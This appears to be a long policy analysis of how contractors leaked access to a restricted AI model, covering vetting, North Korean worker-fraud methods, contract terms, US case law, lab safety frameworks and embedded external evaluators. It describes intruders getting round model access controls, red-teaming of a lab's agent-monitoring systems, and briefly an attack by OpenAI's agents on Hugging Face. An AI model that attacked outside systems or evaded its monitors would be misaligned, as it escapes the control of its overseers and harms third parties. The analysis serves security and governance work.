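| Identity document | A forged document or a name that belongs to nobody | Someone using a real person's stolen identity |
| Criminal record | Convictions under that name | Someone with no convictions, or with another person's clean record |
| References and work history | Invented experience | Someone who rents a profile with years of real activity |
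| Live video interview | A person who doesn't match the document | A paid stand-in, or someone using face-swapping software |

Anthropic leaves contractor vetting to its vendors. According to The Next Web, the company admitted in its August risk report that many vendors on its human feedback platforms could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about in connection with chemical and biological weapons.

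### How North Korean workers pass the checks

Thousands of North Korean IT workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The state keeps an estimated 85 to 90% of what they earn, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, cites a United Nations estimate that the scheme brings in $250 million to $600 million a year.

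The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, from April 2026, describes an operation that earned North Korea more than $5 million. Its members used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies. The employers shipped laptops to what they believed were the workers' homes. Helpers in the United States kept the laptops and connected them to devices that relay the screen, keyboard and mouse over the internet, so that workers overseas could use them. Each employer saw a real American's name, an American address and its own laptop on an American network.

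Such an arrangement would also get around credentials tied to a device, which prove that the right machine is in use but not who is typing. The lab would see the registered laptop, and a helper could touch the hardware key whenever a login required it.

A staffing company can be part of the fraud. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, from May 2026, Erick Prince used his company, Taggcar, to supply "certified" IT workers whom he knew to be overseas and using false identities. The victims paid about $943,000 in salaries and spent more than $1 million checking and repairing their systems. A data vendor that hired through a company like Taggcar could truthfully tell a lab that another firm had vetted its workers.

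The FBI reports that these workers now pay Americans to attend interviews, appear on camera, verify identities and even give fingerprints or urine samples. They also keep fewer laptops in each house, so that one raid does less damage. Recent seizures are consistent with this shift to fewer laptops per house. In October 2024, agents recovered more than 70 laptops and remote access devices from eight locations, or about nine each. In October 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms and the seizure of about 187 devices, or fewer than five per farm. The comparison is rough because the two counts may not include the same kinds of equipment.

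Later that month, the Treasury Department added ten people and one entity to the US sanctions list, as announced in *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. A vendor that hires one of these workers may therefore break sanctions law without knowing it.

These announcements concern ordinary IT jobs and don't mention anyone using an AI lab's models. But data vendors also hire remote workers quickly and in large numbers. In the April case, a worker took export-controlled technical data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The FBI adds that most of these workers have to record their screens for their managers. One of them could therefore copy a model's answers without downloading a file.

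### Adding up weak signs

The FBI advises employers to use "identity in depth", which means repeating checks throughout the job and combining signs that are innocent by themselves, such as remote desktop software and frequent changes of bank account.

Suppose one in every 1,000 of a vendor's workers is an impostor, and each of three signs is five times as common among impostors as among honest workers. If the signs are independent, each one multiplies the odds by five:

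| Signs present | Odds that the worker is an impostor | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None known | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| One | 5 to 999 | 0.5% |
| Two | 25 to 999 | 2.4% |
| Three | 125 to 999 | 11% |

Even among workers who show all three signs, eight out of nine would be honest. An 11% chance justifies an unannounced video call or a request to visit an office, but not a dismissal. The true figure is probably lower, because the signs often occur together for innocent reasons. A worker who has just moved abroad may change banks and connect remotely to a home computer. The FBI warns that aggressive checks carry an unusually high risk of harming legitimate employees.

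### A worker with nothing to hide

As far as anyone has reported, the contractor in Bloomberg's account of the Mythos Preview incident was a real person doing a real job, and would probably have passed every check in the table above. A background check looks for past convictions, false claims and sometimes debts that might make someone easy to bribe. It doesn't reveal curiosity about a new AI model, and most people who are curious never misuse their access.

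Vendors would have difficulty screening out members of groups that hunt for unreleased models, because people join these groups under invented names. Searching every worker's private life would be intrusive and would drive away good testers. Security knowledge doesn't guarantee that a contractor will protect credentials either, since the contractor who published CISA's passwords apparently held a dozen training certificates.

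The Next Web reports that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get the API key, then used models outside their assigned work. Fixing the flaw would have stopped these contractors regardless of their character. Vetting is still worthwhile because it keeps out careless criminals and makes it likely that the name in the vendor's records belongs to someone the lab can find. But a lab should not count on vetting to predict what an honest worker will do when a friend asks to try a new model.

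### What the contract should require

A contract can turn a vague expectation into a duty that the lab can check. For access to an unreleased model, it might include these terms:

| Subject | The vendor's duty | How the lab can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | No worker lets a colleague, a friend or an unapproved AI agent use their credential | Compare the logs with the list of assigned workers |
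| Subcontractors | Any company whose staff or systems handle the credential accepts the same terms | Ask for an up-to-date list of these companies |
| Audits | The lab may inspect access records and key storage | Compare active accounts with the payroll |
| Incidents | The vendor reports a suspected leak within 24 hours, before it has finished investigating | Run a practice report once a year |
| Departures | The vendor reports a departure or change of project the same day | Check whether former workers' credentials still work |

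Notification deadlines can add up along a chain of suppliers. If a leak happens at a subcontractor's subcontractor and each company has 72 hours to tell the next one up, the lab may not hear about it for nine days. Requiring every company to alert the lab directly within 24 hours would cut this to one day.

The deadline for reporting departures matters most at vendors with high turnover. If ten workers leave every week and the vendor reports departures weekly, an average of five former workers still have access at any moment. If the vendor reports daily, the average falls below one.

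Heavy penalties for every leak could backfire, because a vendor that expects to be fined or lose the contract has a reason to hide the leak. A lab could reserve the harshest penalties for leaks that the vendor hid and be more lenient about those it reported promptly. If the vendor is an independent evaluator, access records are usually enough for an audit.

NIST's catalogue of security controls contains most of these duties. Under control PS-7, on external personnel, an organisation must set security requirements for outside providers' staff and monitor whether the providers comply. Providers must also report transfers and departures of anyone who holds the organisation's credentials. As with shared accounts, NIST lets the organisation choose the deadline, so a lab that allowed 30 days could technically comply. SA-9 requires similar oversight of external services, and NIST's guide to supply-chain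 risk, SP 800-161, extends such duties to relevant subcontractors.

### When an authorised user lends access

The main US criminal law on this subject, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits people from using a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access they have. Courts have disagreed about whether it applies to someone who has a valid password but breaks the rules for its use.

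The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The court ruled that he had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper. Under this ruling, a person with valid access to a system exceeds it only by entering parts of the system that are closed to them.

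The court left open whether a gate must be technical, such as a server that refuses the request, or whether a contract is enough. Suppose a contractor uses her own key to query a model she was told not to touch, and the server answers. She has probably committed no crime under this act if only technical barriers count, but she may have if contracts count too. A permission check for each model would therefore strengthen a lab's legal case as well as its security, because someone who got around it would clearly have passed a closed gate. By the same reasoning, contractors who exploited a flaw to obtain a key are in a weaker legal position than someone who only ignored an instruction.

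The federal appeals court for the western states, including California, ruled on borrowed access in 2016 in *United States v. Nosal*, often called Nosal II. After a recruitment firm revoked their access, former employees used a current employee's login, with her consent, to get into its database. The court upheld David Nosal's conviction because the employee had no power to grant permission that the firm had withdrawn. A dissenting judge feared that this reasoning would make criminals of ordinary people who share passwords.

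In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a company collected people's Facebook data with their consent. The court accepted that this consent may have been enough to authorize the access at first, but found that the company broke the law by continuing after Facebook sent it a written demand to stop. Breaking the website's terms of use was not enough by itself to make the access illegal.

The Discord group, which got access through a friend who was a contractor, falls between these cases. Unlike Nosal's colleagues, its members had apparently never had access for Anthropic to revoke. The contractor was lending an employer's access to another company's system, rather than access to their own data as Facebook's users did, so the contractor's consent should carry less weight. A court could reasonably hold that the group needed Anthropic's permission from the start, but neither decision settles the question.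 A lab that can identify a borrower should revoke the key and send a written demand to stop, because any later use would then look much more like the conduct in Power Ventures.

The legal position of a contractor who lends access is also uncertain. A contractor who helps someone break in could be liable as an accomplice. The act separately bans trafficking in passwords, but only with intent to defraud, which fits a reseller far better than someone showing a new model to friends. The contractor would face dismissal or a claim for breach of contract long before a court resolved these questions.

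### Removing a contractor's access

Suppose one of the twelve testers in the earlier example leaves on a Friday. NIST's control PS-4 calls for disabling a departing person's access and revoking their credentials within a set time. At a vendor, this takes several steps:

1. The vendor tells the lab the tester's identifier and last working hour. If it is dismissing the tester, it does this before telling them.
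2. At that hour, the vendor disables the tester's login and ends any open sessions. Disabling a login doesn't always end a session that has already started.
3. The lab revokes the tester's personal keys and removes their registered devices.
4. The vendor lists every other key that the tester created or could read, including those of service accounts. Some keep working after their creator leaves, as Anthropic's workspace keys do.
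5. The vendor replaces each of those keys, moves its programs to the new ones, and has the lab revoke the old ones.
6. The vendor ends the tester's access to code repositories, automated jobs, group chats, shared documents and the private network.
7. The lab tries the old credentials and confirms that each one fails. It then watches for further attempts to use them.

Steps 4 and 5 are the hardest because testers copy keys into scripts, and a script may run every night under a key nobody else remembers. The vendor can search its code and scheduled jobs with a secret scanner, and the lab's logs will show which keys were active recently. If nobody knows what a key is for, the lab can disable it reversibly for a day and see what stops working.

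A search won't find a copy on the tester's own computer, and the lab can't verify that the tester has deleted it. The vendor's list of keys to revoke is therefore more important than its search for files.

The same steps apply when a tester moves to another project. These moves are easier to miss because the person is still on the vendor's payroll.

### What labs and regulators require

The published safety frameworks of the largest labs concentrate on the theft of model weights, and have little to offer on contractors' credentials.

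Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, mentions contractors once. It recommends that, when AI can automate the work of large research teams, developers should be able to stop employees, including the chief executive, and contractors from getting around internal rules on using models. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. Under the policy, a senior official also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships. The policy contains no rules on vetting vendors' workers, issuing keys to them or removing their access.

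In October 2024, Anthropic had non-binding plans for an "enhanced due diligence process" (Anthropic, 2026). Partners who needed weaker safeguards would have to show that they were trustworthy and had a beneficial purpose. This process would not have caught the faulty setting on the human feedback platforms.

In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its main security standard, ASL-3, had to resist. Its report on the standard that month describes the security measures as protecting model weights from non-state attackers. Anthropic argued that weapons-related misuse would require many people to reach an unguarded model, and that they were likelier to do so through a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model past its safeguards) than through stolen weights. The human feedback platforms turned out to be another route, since people there could use unfiltered models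 without stealing weights or using a jailbreak.

Anthropic's newest rules for partners are more specific. On 31 August 2026, it asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Tests should run in a sealed environment that can reach only the model, and the API keys should stay outside it. Partners also have to check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation and monitor the model in real time. In September, Anthropic described these practices as requirements that partners "must meet". The requirements keep API keys away from the model being tested, but they don't cover who at the partner may hold a key, whether several people may share it or what happens when one of them leaves. Anthropic was also preparing practices for partners that use Claude Mythos 5.

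The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes general security controls, such as giving people only the access their job requires. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a security level for each dangerous ability a model might acquire. Neither framework has separate rules for contractors' keys.

Google DeepMind takes its security levels from RAND's work on securing model weights, and Anthropic's policy also refers to them. The five levels cover attackers ranging from amateurs at SL1 to the most capable states' highest-priority operations at SL5, with insiders included from SL3. Because the scale measures how well a lab protects its weights, a lab could in principle reach SL4 and still let a vendor's whole team share one key to query the model.

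The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to addressing this subject. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, covers unauthorised access as well as theft, and its security measures include restrictions on sharing accounts and devices. It also calls for background checks on contractors, but only those who could access unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them, so a data worker who can only send prompts to an unreleased model would not need one.

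| Document | Outside personnel | Contractors' credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy, July 2026 | One mention, in a recommendation for the industry | Nothing |
| Anthropic's partner practices, August 2026 | Testers of pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards | Keys stay outside the test environment; nothing on sharing or departures |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | No separate rules | Nothing specific |
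| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | No separate rules | Nothing specific |
| RAND's security levels | Insiders who might steal weights | Only as a route to the weights |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Background checks for contractors close to the weights | General limits on account sharing |
| NIST's PS-7 | All external providers' staff | Notice of departures, with a deadline the organisation sets |

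Labs may well have stricter terms in private contracts, but outsiders can't check them. Before April 2026, any such terms evidently did not ensure good screening at Anthropic's vendors.

Laws on reporting incidents have a similar gap. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours in urgent cases. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* lists loss of control over a model and a leak of its weights as examples. Lending a key causes neither, so a lab might not have to report a contractor who does it. Under the EU code, labs should send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Unauthorized use of a restricted model through a vendor could count as one, depending on how the lab and the EU's AI Office interpret "serious".

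## Whether contractor leaks defeat restricted release

After the Mythos Preview incident, several security professionals doubted that restricted release could work at all. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. Restricted release protects the public only if outsiders can't use the model.
2. When enough people hold credentials, somebody will leak access.
3. Leaked access gives dangerous people what they need.
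4. Restricted release therefore doesn't protect the public.

Defending restricted release requires rejecting at least one premise of the argument that contractor leaks defeat it. At least one leak is fairly likely, so the premises easier to dispute are that protection is all-or-nothing and that any leak is dangerous.

### The odds of at least one leak

Suppose 1,000 people hold credentials for a restricted model, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking access in a year. The chance of at least one leak is:

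1 − 0.995^1000 = 99.3%

On average there would be five leaks a year. The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| Yearly chance per person | 50 holders | 1,000 holders | 10,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 99.3% | Almost 100% |
| 0.05% | 2.5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.005% | 0.2% | 4.9% | 39% |

The 0.5% rate is invented, but Anthropic's human feedback platforms provide a rough check. About 50,000 people used them in a year, and The Next Web reported that a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key. If "a few" means five, the rate is 0.01%, and the chance of at least one leak among 1,000 holders would be 9.5%. The true rate is probably higher, because this counts only the people Anthropic found out about, but it could still be far below 0.5%.

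Like breaches at vendors, these leaks are unlikely to be independent. Suppose each holder's risk is only 0.1% in four years out of five, and a flaw at a shared vendor raises it to 2.1% in the fifth. The average is still 0.5%. The chance of at least one leak in a given year falls to 71%, but a year with the vendor flaw averages 21 leaks.

Leaks may be more likely at launch, when outsiders are most curious and the lab has had the least time to find mistakes in its permissions. The Discord group got in on launch day. If five leaks a year were spread evenly, the chance of one on that day would be about 1.4%, though a single case can't establish a pattern.

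The number of people with access is also uncertain. The contractor in the Discord group probably had no assignment to Mythos Preview, so a count of the model's authorised users would have missed them. If a service doesn't check permissions for each model, the count should include everyone with a working credential for any model. A lab may then think 1,000 people have access when 10,000 do.

### The critics' case after April 2026

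Lindner, who thought a leak nearly inevitable with so many users, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that each organisation Anthropic added made one more likely.

Jeff Brown, one of the experts IANS consulted, was struck by how ordinary the methods were and described the incident as a basic supply-chain problem that happened to involve AI. He counted shared credentials among the causes, which the better-sourced accounts don't support, but his point doesn't depend on them. If hobbyists could get in with one contractor's help and a guess, so could a well-funded intelligence service. Brown advises companies to rehearse for an adversary with lasting access to a model that finds unknown flaws.

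Jake Williams, another IANS expert, focused on Anthropic's failure to notice the intruders. If the model were as dangerous as its marketing implied, he argued, lacking excellent detection would be "wildly irresponsible". He took this as a sign that Anthropic was holding the model back more for lack of computing capacity than for security. That inference is weak, because a company can sincerely believe a model is dangerous and still guard it badly. But his point about detection undermines the usual defence of hosted models, which is that the lab can monitor them and cut people off, because here Anthropic learned of the intruders from outside.

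Restricted release also keeps out honest defenders. Tech Brew pointed out that the Discord group was using Mythos Preview while CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had no access, according to Axios. A hospital's security team will respect a ban that a criminal will try to get around. Lindner believes defenders who don't use AI cannot keep up with attackers. If he is right, a leaky restriction could be worse than none, because it would hold back thousands of defenders while a few attackers used the model.

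The critics' best argument is that contractor leaks defeat restricted release. It holds if attackers get access more easily than the defenders whom the lab leaves out, even if not every leak reaches a dangerous person.

### Why a leak need not defeat the purpose

Anthropic planned to release models of the same class to the public later, and wanted defenders to have a head start. That head start can be useful even if it is imperfect. Mozilla released Firefox patches within two weeks of the announcement, and even someone with stolen access to the model can't use a patched flaw against an updated browser.

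Delay does less good where patching is slow. An attacker may need only one flaw, so fixing half of those in a program may not keep the attacker out, and a fix protects nobody until users install it. The delay would also end as soon as any competitor sold a comparable model to everyone, however well Anthropic guarded its own. OpenAI introduced its own restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week after Mythos Preview.

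A small leak can also produce far fewer attackers than a public release. Suppose a release would reach ten million people, and one in 100,000 of them would use the model for a serious attack, which makes 100 attackers. Now suppose a leak reaches ten people. People who seek out forbidden access may be more dangerous than average, so assume one in 100 of them would attack. The leak then adds 0.1 attackers on average, a thousandth as many as the release. However, one intelligence service could do more harm than 100 amateurs, and it is also the kind of intruder most likely to gain access.

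The lab can also cut off leaked access quickly once it learns of the leak, as Anthropic did with the contractors' key. But if detection is as slow as Williams said it was, cutting off access protects mainly against long-term use, such as reselling access or copying a model's outputs in bulk.

Finally, the known intruders apparently built websites, and Lindner's claim that China must already have had access goes well beyond that evidence. If an analyst had put the chance of Chinese access at 10% before the incident, the news should raise that estimate, because it shows that getting in was easy. If the news was three times as likely if China had access as if it didn't, the odds of access rise from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. That would be a serious risk, but not a near certainty. The hobbyists' harmless use isn't much comfort, since a state would have kept its access quiet.

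The sceptics' conclusion is therefore too strong. Restricted release can reduce the number of attackers and give some defenders time, even when access leaks. But labs can't rely on it to keep a capable state out for months, and a lab that justifies a restriction on that ground needs much better controls than Anthropic seems to have had in April.

### Fewer outsiders, less scrutiny

The simplest way to reduce leaks is to give fewer outsiders access, but removing independent evaluators would barely reduce them. Removing a dozen evaluators from a group of 1,000 people with access would cut the average number of leaks from 5 a year to 4.94. Data workers and employees of partner companies are the larger groups, so a lab that wants fewer leaks should start by reducing access for those groups.

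The public would lose much more without the evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even the usual outside tests, which cover only the finished model shortly before release, come too late. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Its example is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which stemmed from an earlier stage of development than those tests would have covered. Apollo Research benefits from demand for this kind of evaluation because it does such work itself, but its reasoning is sound, since nobody can judge a company's monitoring by questioning a finished model.

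Outsiders can also improve a lab's security. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In a similar exercise at OpenAI, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, also found new weaknesses. A lab that shut out such people to protect its models might miss weaknesses in its own defences.

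### The power to withhold access

A lab that controls every credential can monitor an evaluator's work and decide whether to grant them access again. Even without a threat, an evaluator who depends on that access has a reason to soften their criticism.

METR's own account of its *Frontier Risk Report* gives the clearest evidence that an evaluator's need for good relationships with companies can affect what it publishes. METR let each of the four companies leave the pilot silently before approving the use of their non-public information. It acknowledged that this need influenced that decision and how hard it resisted redactions, the deletions companies request before publication. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful evaluator might have omitted such claims anyway, but readers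 can't tell how much of its caution came from weak evidence and how much from wanting to be invited back.

Confidentiality makes the outsiders who know most about a lab among the least free to discuss it. METR, for example, tells its staff to base any comments about labs on public information alone and to avoid sweeping judgments outside official communications. The rule makes sense for an organisation that holds secrets from several rival labs.

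Bak-Coleman illustrates the problem with a story about an evaluator assessing a company run by his sister, who offers him a job at four times his salary during the work. He worries that he will lose both the job and future evaluations unless his report is glowing (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). The story is a caricature, but a job offer is easier to regulate than the hope of future access, because an evaluator can disclose an offer and step aside, while every evaluator who wants to keep working needs access.

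### Remote keys, hosted workspaces and embedded staff

Labs can give evaluators access in three main ways, which differ in what can leak and in how much the evaluators can learn:

| | Remote keys | Lab-hosted workspace | Embedded staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the credentials are | On the evaluator's systems | On the lab's machines | On the lab's machines |
| Main security risk | Someone steals or lends a key | An evaluator carries out information | An evaluator carries out more information |
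| What evaluators can study | The model's answers and anything the lab sends | Selected internal records as well | Daily work and informal conversations as well |
| What the lab can observe | Requests to the model | Most work on its machines | Most work on its machines, and meetings |
| How the lab can end access | It revokes the key | It ends the visit | It ends the placement |

Remote keys give evaluators the most privacy because evaluators can keep their test questions and notes on their own computers. A second team with a key can also repeat the test. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers repeatable tests and expertise important, as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

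Remote keys require the evaluator to have good security. In February 2026, METR described its controls, which included preapproved devices, a list of programs allowed to run on its computers, and automatic alerts about suspicious behaviour. The next month, a thief stole its key to public models. METR believes the thief reached no sensitive information, which suggests that separating ordinary keys from sensitive ones worked even though other controls failed.

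Having evaluators work on the lab's machines removes most of the risk of a stolen key. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that embedding evaluators in the lab allows deeper access under stronger security controls. However, a dishonest evaluator inside the lab's offices could learn things that no API key would reveal. The lab can also watch the evaluator's work more closely, which can make the evaluation less independent.

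### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the closest to true embedding. The six METR employees can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. The comparison is too favorable, because Anthropic can end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners.

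Anthropic gave up the right to veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

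METR describes Anthropic's rights in that assessment as covering any non-public information, which is much broader than the narrow categories in the October announcement. The assessment may have followed a separate agreement. Even though there was no veto, readers did not get enough evidence to check the conclusions themselves. They did learn that evidence was missing, and METR listed the important items it could and could not discuss, which is a real improvement on a report that doesn't disclose its gaps.

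### OpenAI's terms for its four assessors

OpenAI's pilots are closer to hosted workspaces. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its pilot doesn't provide this. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, provides their devices and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce and its staff take no payment, although OpenAI pays for computing.

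Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' access is too narrow and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx values such conversations because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. A nervous employee is unlikely to do so if management has been told. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

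Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or it can establish the information independently. It may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms and welcomes the pilots, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise. That seems a fair judgment of a voluntary programme.

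The most important term for restricted release is in Transluce's agreement. Its team will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The public will therefore get findings only about released models, which outsiders can already test to some extent. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can still publish which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

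### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has proposed common terms for embedding evaluators in AI labs. More than 100 people signed its open letter of 18 September (AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, 2026). Under these terms, labs may not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or tie any reward to their findings. Evaluators keep full editorial control and publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Each lab should host several organisations and let them explain where they disagree.

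By these standards, Anthropic's right to redact and OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal models both limit editorial control. Goodfire's role at OpenAI is hard to classify. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Such work may make models safer, but it doesn't replace an independent report.

The forum also has a more detailed standard called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document its conditions at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that it can't stop a lab from using future access as leverage. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which should help with employment conflicts but do little about future access.

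A longer commitment would help more. A lab could promise an evaluator two years of access, to be ended early only for a security reason, and have an outside body review any such decision. The evaluator could then publish a harsh report in the third month without risking the remaining 21 months of access. GovAI's recommendation of continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter, also supports longer access. The lab could still disable a compromised credential at once, but it would have to replace it if the evaluator had done nothing wrong.

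### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

Anthropic could best help settle the argument over leaks by letting an independent investigator compare every account that used Mythos Preview with the list of authorised people. If the investigator found several unrelated groups of intruders, or requests for working exploits, the critics would be largely right. If the Discord group and a few contractors were the only intruders, the case for restricted release would be stronger.

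A year without detected leaks would be informative if the lab could detect leaks reliably. If 1,000 people hold credentials and each has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of no leaks is only 0.7%, so an audit that found none would be strong evidence against a risk that high. But if the audit could catch only half of all leaks, it would still have an 8% chance of finding none. A lab could measure how well it detects leaks by hiring testers to misuse vendor accounts without warning its security team, then publish how long the team took to notice.

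To judge the value of delay, researchers would need to know when partners found each flaw, fixed it and got the fix to most users. They could compare these dates with the first attacks on the same flaws and with the release of the first comparable public model. If most users were still unprotected by then, the restriction had achieved little. If partners patched faster than organisations without access, the difference would show how much those organisations had lost by being left out.

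The best evidence of evaluators' independence would be how labs treat them after bad reviews. Evaluators could publish every request for access, the lab's answer and whether the lab renewed the arrangement. If labs renewed as often after harsh reports as after favorable ones, evaluators' fear of losing access would look exaggerated, unless they had softened their reports to keep it. With so few evaluators, a pattern could take years to emerge. The list of refused requests that Transluce has promised would be an early part of that record.
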